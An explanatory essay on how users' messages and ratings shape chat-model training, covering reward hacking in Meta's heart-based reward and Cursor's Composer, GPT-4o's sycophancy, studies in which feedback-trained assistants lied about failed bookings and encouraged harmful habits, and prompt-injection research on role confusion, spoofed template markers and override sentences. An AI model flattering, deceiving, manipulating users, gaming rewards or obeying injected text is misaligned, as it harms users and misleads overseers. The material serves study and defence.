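The shared prompt cancels out of the DPO loss only if both replies follow exactly the same text and the software adds up the log probabilities. Some variants of DPO average them per token instead, which divides the prompt's log probability by two different lengths, so it no longer cancels. If a pair consists of two conversations that split several turns earlier, the user messages after the split differ too, and the developer has to mask them.

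### Why agents' tool output needs a mask

An agent's episode mixes text the model wrote with text that software inserted, such as search results. In the derivation of the policy gradient, a search result is part of the environment, like a user's later message, and has no term in the gradient. But the training software receives all the text as a single sequence of tokens, and unless a mask marks the search results, it treats them as if the model had written them.

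In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to write search queries while reasoning and rewarded them for correct final answers. They masked the text the search engine returned. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) uses the same rule and explains that without it, a model would learn to generate external content instead of learning when and how to search.

*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models with a simulated search engine, compared training with and without masking the retrieved documents, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks was 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without it. Without masking, five scores fell by about two points each, the other two did not change, and the reward during training dropped substantially. This is a single comparison on a small model, but the result is in the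 direction expected from the derivation.

The result is consistent with the experiments in which agents gained from predicting a terminal's output, because those experiments added prediction as a separate task with its own weight. When a developer forgets the mask in reinforcement learning, the reward also scales the training signal from the tool's text. The model then learns to make an accurate search result less likely whenever its own answer was wrong.

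### Which prompts the developer samples

The policy gradient averages over the prompts the developer samples, many of which come from users. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that OpenAI collected prompts for InstructGPT from its customers. If 40% of the sampled prompts ask for code, about 40% of the updates concern code. Users thus influence which situations a model practices, even when a program or paid raters score the replies.

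The sample also determines whose tastes count as typical. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to summarize the preferences of 5,000 people in WildChat, the public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It found that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. They were more divided on length, with 49.9% preferring full answers and 36.0% concise ones. If a developer pools everyone's feedback, the model will probably learn the majority taste as its default, and users with other tastes will have to ask for something different.

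### Training on reactions

Ratings are a more direct channel for user influence. In 2025, Meta tested one such rating, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta chose this signal. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

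The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. To check it, they compared its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts that each had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from trained annotators and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the team varied the weight on predicted hearts. They assigned users at random to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

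| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

These gains are relative to a very low starting rate. A 28% increase meant that 128 messages in 100,000 received a heart instead of 100. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

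The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without serving its purpose.

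Part of the problem is that users' reactions are a poor record of their preferences. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying or liking a reply as depending on both whether the user was pleased and whether the user bothered to react. Han and colleagues' reward model learned from data in which a reply that pleased a user who didn't react had the same label as a reply that annoyed the user. It also tended to score refusals low even when refusing was right, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

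The coding company Cursor trains its model Composer on users' reactions while the product is in use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours, from collecting reactions to releasing new weights. In a live test of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%.

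Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

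### Learning from what users write next

Most users never click a feedback button, but many complain in their messages. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. Recent methods use such feedback to adjust the assistant's previous reply.

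Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this by having the model process its own reply twice. In one of their examples, the user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The software first computes the probability of each token in the reply given the conversation up to that point. It then adds the user's objection to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and computes the probabilities again. The advantage of token yᵢ is the difference:

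advantage = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here o is the user's follow-up message. Given the objection, the model assigns "water is wet" a lower probability, so these tokens have negative advantages and training makes them less likely. If the user changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 times 4 after the assistant has drafted an email, the probabilities with and without the follow-up are nearly the same and the weights hardly change.

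This method uses the follow-up message only as context, never as a training target. A user's wording can still influence the model, but more weakly. If people keep asking for "Dear" instead of "Hey" in their emails, the model will become more likely to write "Dear" without being asked.

The team trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and performance on hard math and coding prompts fell slightly.

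On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the new method raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 46.1%. Imitation does not explain this gain, because ordinary SFT on the assistant replies in the same conversations cut the win rate to 18.9% and lowered all four of the other scores. Many of those replies came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The new method uses these complaints to correct replies that SFT would copy.

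Jin and colleagues turn users' complaints into preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrites its earlier reply using the user's feedback, and DPO then trains the model to make the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The prompt, which includes a summary of the user's preferences, is the same for both replies, so its probability cancels out of the DPO loss. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The win rate rose from 31.3% to 54.9%.

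The users' complaints account for only part of this gain. When the model wrote its new replies without seeing the feedback, the win rate still reached 47.3%. The team also discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs of low overall quality. Without this filtering, the improvement shrank to 2.5 points, so the raw complaints were too noisy to help much until another model had checked the resulting rewrites.

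*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of signal for personal agents. A judge model uses the user's next message to score the agent's previous action as good, bad or neutral. If the message also contains a correction, the judge condenses it into a hint, and training moves the agent toward what it would have written with the hint in its prompt. In tests with simulated users from several professions, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

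A model that adapts so quickly can also adapt in bad directions. In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user's preference changed from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

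In the best-known case of users' ratings making a commercial model worse, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how recent its data was. It had also added a reward in reinforcement learning based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because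 they can favor agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

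The test with users could hardly have revealed the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, however it gets them.

On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user test results look good.

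OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. It does show that role separation offers no protection here, because the flattering sentences were in the assistant's text and even a perfect mask on user messages would not have excluded them.

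### Serving a wish without copying a sentence

A model can learn to flatter without training on flattering text from users. For example, it might write several replies to someone who is proud of a bad business plan. If one reply praises the plan and the user clicks thumbs-up, training makes praise more likely in similar situations. The model can recognize those situations because the user's messages remain part of its input even when they are masked from the loss.

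A model rewarded for agreeing can tell each user what that user already thinks, whereas a model that imitated its users' political opinions would repeat those opinions to everyone. The difference shrinks if most raters share an opinion, because the reward then favors that opinion in general.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about half a year before the GPT-4o episode. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model that its developer had trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The team repeatedly trained the chat model on replies labelled good or bad.

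In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users treated the assistant as a therapist and talked about a harmful habit they wanted to continue, and it learned to encourage the habit. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training, although the ratings didn't describe how to lie or manipulate.

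The team then changed the mix of simulated therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues note that it is harder for a model to target paid annotators this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, but the prompt contains the user's own messages.

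Standard tests would have missed much of this. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing in safety data helped little, even at up to 75% of the training set. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and began talking users out of the trip instead.

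Because the experiments used simulated users, they support only limited conclusions about real ones. The team acknowledges that one of its settings, in which people enjoy acting on harmful advice and then rate the assistant highly, is unrealistic. In the main therapy experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without such hints. The experiments are good evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but they don't estimate how many real users do.

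### Limiting any one user's influence

Users can also shift a model by planting prompts or ratings. In response, developers can filter the data, cap each user's contributions and check the raters.

Filtering works only partly. Wan and colleagues tested it on planted examples in fine-tuning data, not on planted ratings. Removing the examples that were hardest for a model to predict caught many of the planted ones but also removed a moderate amount of ordinary data, and they judged the overall protection to be only moderate. When Han and colleagues tried to filter out hearts that rewarded unsafe replies, the reward model's bias against refusals barely decreased, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward.

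If each account can supply at most 10 of 14,000 training conversations, its share stays below 0.1%. Such a limit need not make the model worse. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 users with an equal amount from just 10, and the model trained on data from the larger group was better. But a per-account limit doesn't stop someone from contributing more through many accounts. It also wouldn't have protected the susceptible 2% of users in the therapy experiment, whose ratings did harm even though no one contributed a disproportionate number.

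Developers can check paid raters more closely than the public. They can ask several people to judge the same reply, mix in replies whose quality they already know, and review the work of anyone who often disagrees. The judgments of checked raters can then help offset the public's. But in the most aggressive version of Meta's experiment, the helpfulness score fell by 16% even though the rewards based on trained annotators had more than three times the weight of the hearts.

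## Whether models read the tag or the writing style

Training software always has a record of who wrote each message, but the model receives only the tokens. In ordinary training data, these indicate a message's role explicitly through the tag and indirectly through the writing style. Users tend to make short requests, tools return web pages or structured data, and assistants answer in tidy paragraphs.

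The tag and the writing style nearly always agree in training, so a model can learn roles from either. Suppose style alone correctly identifies the role of 999 messages in every 1,000. A model that relies on style gets one role wrong, and learning to read tags as well could lower the loss only on the text that follows that one message. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the model to read the tag.

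A model could easily read the role tag. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, it only has to look back to the most recent special token and read the role name after it. A two-layer network could do this, and chat models have dozens of layers. But less reliable methods also work almost perfectly on the training data, and a model may learn one of them instead.

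### OpenAI's hope and Willison's objection

OpenAI's ChatML document, preserved in edwardzjl's copy, suggested that tags might eventually solve prompt injection, which assumed that models would rely on them. Two months after ChatML appeared, Willison (2023) criticized a related idea in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*. An online course made in partnership with OpenAI had advised programmers to put untrusted text between typed delimiters, such as triple backticks, so that the model would summarize the text instead of obeying it. Willison showed that a user could defeat this by typing the same delimiters. Stripping delimiters from the input didn't help either, because a second example drew the model away from its task without using any.

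Willison's explanation was that a model receives only a list of integers, and that any difference between instructions and user input is "flattened down to that sequence of integers". Special tokens are integers too, but users can't produce them. They therefore reliably show who wrote what, though the model won't necessarily use them that way.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that one of the main reasons prompt injection works is that models often give system prompts the same priority as text from untrusted users. They proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* still calls prompt injection "an evolving security challenge".

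### How role probes work

When a model obeys a message it should have ignored, its output doesn't show whether it mistook the message's role or recognized the role and obeyed anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to separate the two explanations by measuring how models represent roles internally.

The role probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results for each possible role, and converts the totals into probabilities.

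Ye and colleagues trained the probe on passages of ordinary web text. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy in the tags of a different role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool). The words were the same in every copy, so the probe could tell the copies apart only by the tag's effect on the activations. In a real chat, the model's reasoning has a reasoning tag and also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on real chats could have learned to detect the style instead of the tag. They used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens for each model, or about 1.28 million tokens across the five copies, and did not train the probe on the tag tokens themselves.

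The model could also have used position to identify the role. In many templates, the assistant's answer comes after its reasoning, so the answer's tokens are further from the start of the text. The team put random filler in the reasoning block before each assistant passage, and matching filler at the start of the other copies, to make the positions similar.

For each token, the trained probe gives the probability of each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the others "Userness", "Assistantness", "Toolness" and "Systemness".

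### The same conversation with three sets of tags

The team first applied the probes to a conversation in which a user asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b two questions about growing tomatoes. The text included the model's reasoning about each question and its answers. They ran it through the model with the correct tags, then with no tags, and finally with the whole conversation inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to each kind of text's original role.

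| Tags in the input | Reasoning-style text: CoTness | User-style text: Userness | Assistant-style text: Assistantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| No tags | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

In the last row, Userness was 2% for the reasoning-style text and 1% for the assistant-style text. If the model had relied on the tags, Userness would have been close to 100% for all three kinds of text.

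The probe was trained only on how tags change activations, yet it gave much the same answer for untagged text. Ye and colleagues conclude that writing like a reasoning model changes the activations in the same direction as a reasoning tag does, and that style overrides the tag when the two conflict. In what they call role confusion, a model treats text as coming from a role other than the one its tag marks, so text that imitates a trusted role can gain that role's authority.

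A single conversation could be unusual, so the team repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open models. They kept the real users' messages but had each model write new answers, so the assistant's text was in the model's own style. They then put each whole conversation inside tool tags. The next table shows the results for the users' messages.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Toolness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
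|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag raised Toolness by 6 to 15 points, but the users' messages still registered mainly as user text. The tag affected the models' own answers even less, with Assistantness between 85% and 98% inside tool tags.

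### What counts as style

To find out which features mattered, Ye and colleagues had another model imitate gpt-oss-20b's reasoning style, and placed the resulting passages in user messages. The imitations averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, perhaps because they exaggerated its mannerisms. Replacing the phrase "The user", with which such reasoning often begins, lowered the figure to 65%. Rewriting the clipped fragments as normal sentences lowered it to 42%, and removing all the mannerisms lowered it to 20%.

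Some of these cues come from the chat template rather than from writing style. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. "The" without a leading space is a different token from "The" in the middle of a sentence. Only the version without the space strongly raised CoTness.

Position was the dominant cue for system prompts. The team removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into the text. The system prompt had a Systemness of about 5%. Untagged text at the beginning approached 100%, and Systemness fell steadily further into the text. This would help explain why long system prompts lose influence over a model, although the team tested only one model and training on system prompts varies widely.

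### Whether the probes capture a cause

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it recognized roles in real, correctly tagged conversations as well as in the artificial copies. This check guards against probes that learned a quirk of the copies. But style and tag agree in real conversations, so the check could also favor probes that respond to style. The probes are more convincing if they also predict what the model does.

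In one experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b read a web page that contained an instruction. The team varied only the words around the instruction, some of which stated where it came from. Over 1,000 trials, the agent carried out the instruction 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The relationship held after accounting for the stated source. In a regression, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds that the agent obeyed by about 1.8.

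The probes also helped predict the outcome of open conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The team measured the ratio of Systemness to Userness in 160 such prompts before the model replied. Predictions based on this ratio scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on the number of tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers usually test whether an internal feature causes a behavior by changing the feature directly. Steering does this by adding a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations, and patching does it by copying activations from one run into another. An independent replication tried both on role confusion, with inconclusive results. Steering was too weak to change the model's behavior. Patching did change it, but so did a random disturbance of the same size. About 95% of the difference between styled and rewritten text lay outside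 the directions that the probes measure, and the probes lost their predictive power among texts of the same style.

charlescye, one of the authors of the role confusion paper, replied that the probes' directions are measurements taken downstream of the model's role feature, and do not control it. The team's own early steering results had looked good but proved fragile. The paper's causal claim, in this account, concerns role confusion itself, and rests on a method that economists use when they can't manipulate a cause directly. They vary something else that affects it, and see whether the outcome changes too.

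The web page experiment varied the words around a fixed instruction. Both Userness and obedience changed, and obedience can't have caused Userness because the team measured Userness before the model wrote anything. A third factor that caused both changes would have to respond to real tags and to statements about the source, and also influence obedience. charlescye argues that anything with all three properties would be the role, or part of it.

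This argument holds only if the surrounding words affect obedience solely by changing the role the model perceives, which is hard to guarantee. Some wordings may also make an instruction look more complete, or more clearly separate from the page around it, and a model might follow it more often for that reason. charlescye concedes that the evidence from rewriting is weaker still, because a rewrite changes many things at once.

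Edelman and colleagues found more direct evidence that misattribution and obedience go together. They asked models which role had sent each part of a conversation. A model attributed part of a tool's output to the wrong role if and only if that part imitated another role and the model had obeyed it. However, they describe the earlier probes as inconsistent for interpreting models. Similar probes trained on whole artificial conversations, with messages made of random tokens, gave much more reliable results.

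These improved probes separated ordinary tool output from successful imitations of the user almost perfectly, although their training data contained no imitations. A developer could use them to flag imitations by comparing the probe's reading with the true role of each message, which the software records. The probes would not detect harmful instructions that don't imitate another role. Together, the experiments make it likely that role cues affect what models do, but they don't identify which part of the model is responsible.

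### Whether newer models have improved

Ye and colleagues probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and most of the commercial models whose behavior they tested date from 2025. Later models resist many of the same tricks. They may recognize roles better, or they may only have learned to spot suspicious text.

Ye and colleagues expect the second. A model that can't identify its own reasoning by the tag can resist imitations only by relying less on all text that sounds like reasoning, including its own. Its reasoning would then predict its next actions less well. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks has had this effect, and has noticed that models good at detecting tampered text also tend to resist prompt injection. But this is an impression, and charlescye says it is unclear whether models told to look for injections distinguish roles better or just detect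 text unlike their usual output.

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues published tests of models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and several versions of Google's Gemini. They compared how often each model carried out a task when the user asked for it and when text in a tool's output posed as the user. Claude Opus 5 did so in 28.6% of cases when the user asked and 29.7% when the text posed as the user. Across six models, the second rate was 63% to 104% of the first. These figures come from a permissive setup in which nothing filtered the tool's output, but they show that the problem is not confined to older or smaller models.

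The team then tested two kinds of misleading cue separately. In the first test, they put the contents of several real messages inside a single message, so that the wording suggested one sender and the tag indicated another. In the second, they filled the messages with random web text, which has no typical sender, and added plain text that resembled the template's markers. In both tests, they asked the model whether a given snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content but failed on the imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with the markers.

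This complicates the claim that models rely on writing style. Gemini 3.6 Flash had largely stopped relying on content and instead relied on the appearance of a tag, but it failed to distinguish real special tokens from ordinary text that looked similar.

A toy experiment suggests how training could produce this pattern. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations in which users, assistants and tools favored different tokens. During pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no speaker labels, and the rest had labels in ordinary text. In the next stage, every message had special tokens marking the speaker, and the loss covered only the assistant's messages. The model then handled normal conversations almost perfectly, but it identified speakers by content, with its attention going almost entirely to nearby content tokens.

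Next, the team added conversations that paired misleading content with correct replies. The model learned to resist that content but became vulnerable to imitation markers, which it had previously ignored. It now relied on the latest role name, whether or not a real special token came before it.

The team found a similar limit in Qwen3.5-27B, which at first failed completely on both kinds of cue. After training on one kind, it did very well on new examples of that kind, but training on imitation markers didn't improve its accuracy on misleading content. Training on misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of imitation marker to at most 36.2%, and didn't help with markers in Qwen's own format.

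Role tags affect behavior. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same text under different role labels and found that the label affects whether a model explicitly flags errors. The experiment also showed why researchers have to check what a template does with a label. Gemma-3-12B's template turns system messages into user messages and drops tool messages, so for Gemma two of the conditions were identical, and in a third the text never reached the model.

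The experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* show that current models don't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the paper with the same title, took the results as confirmation that models cannot do this, which goes further than the evidence. A model could still learn the method that Edelman and colleagues describe, reading the role name after the last special token, if its training encouraged this.

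### Shortcuts that models learn in place of roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, examined why training meant to teach roles can fail. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then gave it system prompts with rules about when to refuse, such as a rule against recommending specific investments. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rules, placing it in either the user's message or the system prompt.

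A model that understood roles should refuse in the first case and be more willing to comply in the second, where the sentence comes from the same source as the rules. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. The fine-tuned version refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Fine-tuning made the model appear safer, but it also made it less sensitive to role, since it now refused almost equally often in both cases.

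To study this without teaching a model to recognize attacks, the team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples. In one, the system prompt asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The model was supposed to reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. The team then tested the model on messages written to make it abandon its system prompt, many of them devised by players of online games. Its success rates in resisting these messages rose from between 0% and 10% to between 33% and 90%.

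But when the team swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model rely on this shortcut much less. On a test of keeping the system prompt secret, the success rate rose from 33% to 96%.

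After this training, the model still used another shortcut, giving special weight to whatever came first. When the team put a few general sentences, starting with "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system prompt, success on a simple password test fell from 100% to below 50%. Meaningless filler tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that a model uses to keep track of word order. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that early text registers as system text whatever its tag.

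More examples with inserted sentences reduced this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expected others to turn up. They suspected that the roles differed too little in the input, where a few marker tokens separate the messages and all other tokens look the same under every role.

Their repair adds a gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages. If the last system token is number 7, the first user token would normally be number 8. With a gap of 512, it is number 520, and the numbering continues from there. The order within each message stays the same, but the shifted numbers mark every user token as belonging to a different part of the input. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the marker tokens, using the original dataset without swapped examples.

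| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, keeping the prompt secret | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, refusing access without the password | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, keeping the prompt secret | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, refusing access without the password | 37% | 37% | 50% |

On two easier tests, all the methods scored at least 85%, and the gap lowered one of Llama's scores from 90% to 85%. Strengthening the markers helped little, which supports the team's view that a signal on every token works better than one at the boundary. On ordinary password inputs, Llama's accuracy was 98% without a gap and 96% or 97% with one, depending on the gap's size.

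The experiments tested models with 8 or 9 billion weights and used only two roles. In a long chat, the user and assistant alternate many times, so a single gap after the system prompt would not distinguish them.

### Adding the role to every token

Other researchers have put the role into the token's embedding, the list of numbers with which a model first represents each token. Normally a word has the same embedding under every tag, so the model has to carry information about the role from the tag to the word through attention. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), Wu and colleagues gave each role a list of numbers of its own, learned in training, and added it to the embedding of every token in that role:

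input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

The software adds the role's numbers based on who actually sent the text, so users can't forge them. Wu and colleagues reported that this improved average accuracy under attack by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Scores for following ordinary instructions rose by up to 4.1%.

*ASIDE* (2025), by Zverev and colleagues, distinguishes instructions from data by rotating the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaving those of instructions unchanged, which adds no weights to the model. The simplest such rotation splits an embedding's numbers into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The result has the same length as the original embedding and is at right angles to it, since a · (−b) + b · a = 0. After fine-tuning, models modified this way separated instructions from data much better than ordinary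 ones, with no loss of usefulness. They also resisted prompt injection better, without any training aimed at it.

Edelman and colleagues note that neither Wu's group nor Wang's tested its method on text that imitates the template's markers. They also mention a more radical design from Su and colleagues (2026), which gives each role its own stream of tokens.

A signal that users can't forge is still of no use if the model ignores it, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will pay attention to it. The most that a model can gain by reading the role is the resulting reduction in the loss:

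gain = average of [log p(y | text, role) − log p(y | text)]

Here y is the reply, and p is the best possible prediction from the information after the bar. If the text always reveals the role, the two predictions are the same and the gain is zero. This is true whether the role appears as a tag, a gap in the position numbers or part of every embedding. The last two make the role easier to read, which may be why they help, but they don't make it more informative.

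Training can teach a model to use the role tag only through examples in which role and style conflict, such as Wang and colleagues' swapped messages. Developers would need a wide variety of these examples, because training Qwen3.5-27B on one kind of cue helped it little with the other.

charlescye also expects that getting models to use role embeddings will be the hard part, and suspects that models inherit much of their behavior around roles from pretraining. A habit of identifying speakers by how they write, learned that early, may be difficult to override.

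### What this implies for imitation

These experiments tested how models read text, not whether a habit trained under one role appears under another, so their implications for imitation are an inference. If models use style partly in place of the tag, a habit learned from text under one tag may become tied to the style of that text and appear wherever the style does.

Relying on writing style instead of the tag would do no harm in most chats, because the assistant writes in its own manner and either cue would keep users' habits out of its replies. The risk would be greatest when an assistant writes as a user might, such as when it drafts a complaint in a customer's voice or plays a character in a forum argument. A model trained on unmasked user messages might then reproduce its users' insults or mistaken beliefs, because it would associate them with that style despite the assistant tag.

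Users also paste text from chatbots into their messages. This text has a user tag but an assistant's style, and in the probe experiments, assistant-style text inside a user message kept an Assistantness of 92%. If the loss included the pasted text, the model might learn from it, including its errors, almost as it learns from its own example replies. The argument that users' text is harmless if correctly labeled would then fail for pasted chatbot text.

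A loss mask would exclude the pasted passage, since it goes by who sent the message and doesn't depend on the model's recognizing the role. Role confusion is therefore a reason to prefer masking to labels alone, but it could still change how masking affects the model. Ye and colleagues propose that masking lets the activations on users' tokens serve comprehension only, because they never have to predict the next token. They offer this as a theory, without an experiment. If it is right, then when a model processes assistant-style text in a user message as its own, its activations on that text would partly serve prediction as well.

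One could test the inference by training two copies of a model on user messages with the same content, without masking the loss on those messages. One copy would train on the messages as users wrote them, and the other on versions rewritten in the assistant's style but still under the user tag. The two copies should behave alike as assistants if models rely on the tag, but if they rely on style, the second copy's behavior should reflect more of what the messages contain.

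## Mixing up speakers during a conversation

A chat model can also mix up speakers in the middle of a conversation. It may copy the user's manner or opinions from its context, write the user's next message, or treat its own text as the user's and act on it. Because the model's weights don't change during the conversation, none of these errors carries over to a new one. But an agent that mistakes its own words for the user's permission can still do lasting damage.

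### Copying the user's voice

Copying from context is easiest to notice in speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally spoke in a voice like the user's. The same neural network processed and produced audio, so the sound of the user's voice was part of the context for the model's reply.

OpenAI had trained the model to imitate the voice sample in the system message. The model therefore learned to copy a voice from its context, and in these failures it presumably copied the wrong one.

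OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors and used in the example replies for training. A separate classifier checked the voice as the model spoke and blocked the output if it didn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The test recordings included other preset voices, various human voices, and clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, meaning that 4% and 5% of its alarms, respectively, were false.

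The model could still switch to another voice, but OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal because the classifier would end the conversation. The company acknowledged that the classifier also ended some conversations unnecessarily when people spoke languages other than English.

The classifier's task was relatively easy because the correct voice was known in advance. Text is harder to check this way because an assistant may have good reasons to quote a user, write in the user's style or agree with the user.

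### Drifting toward the other speaker

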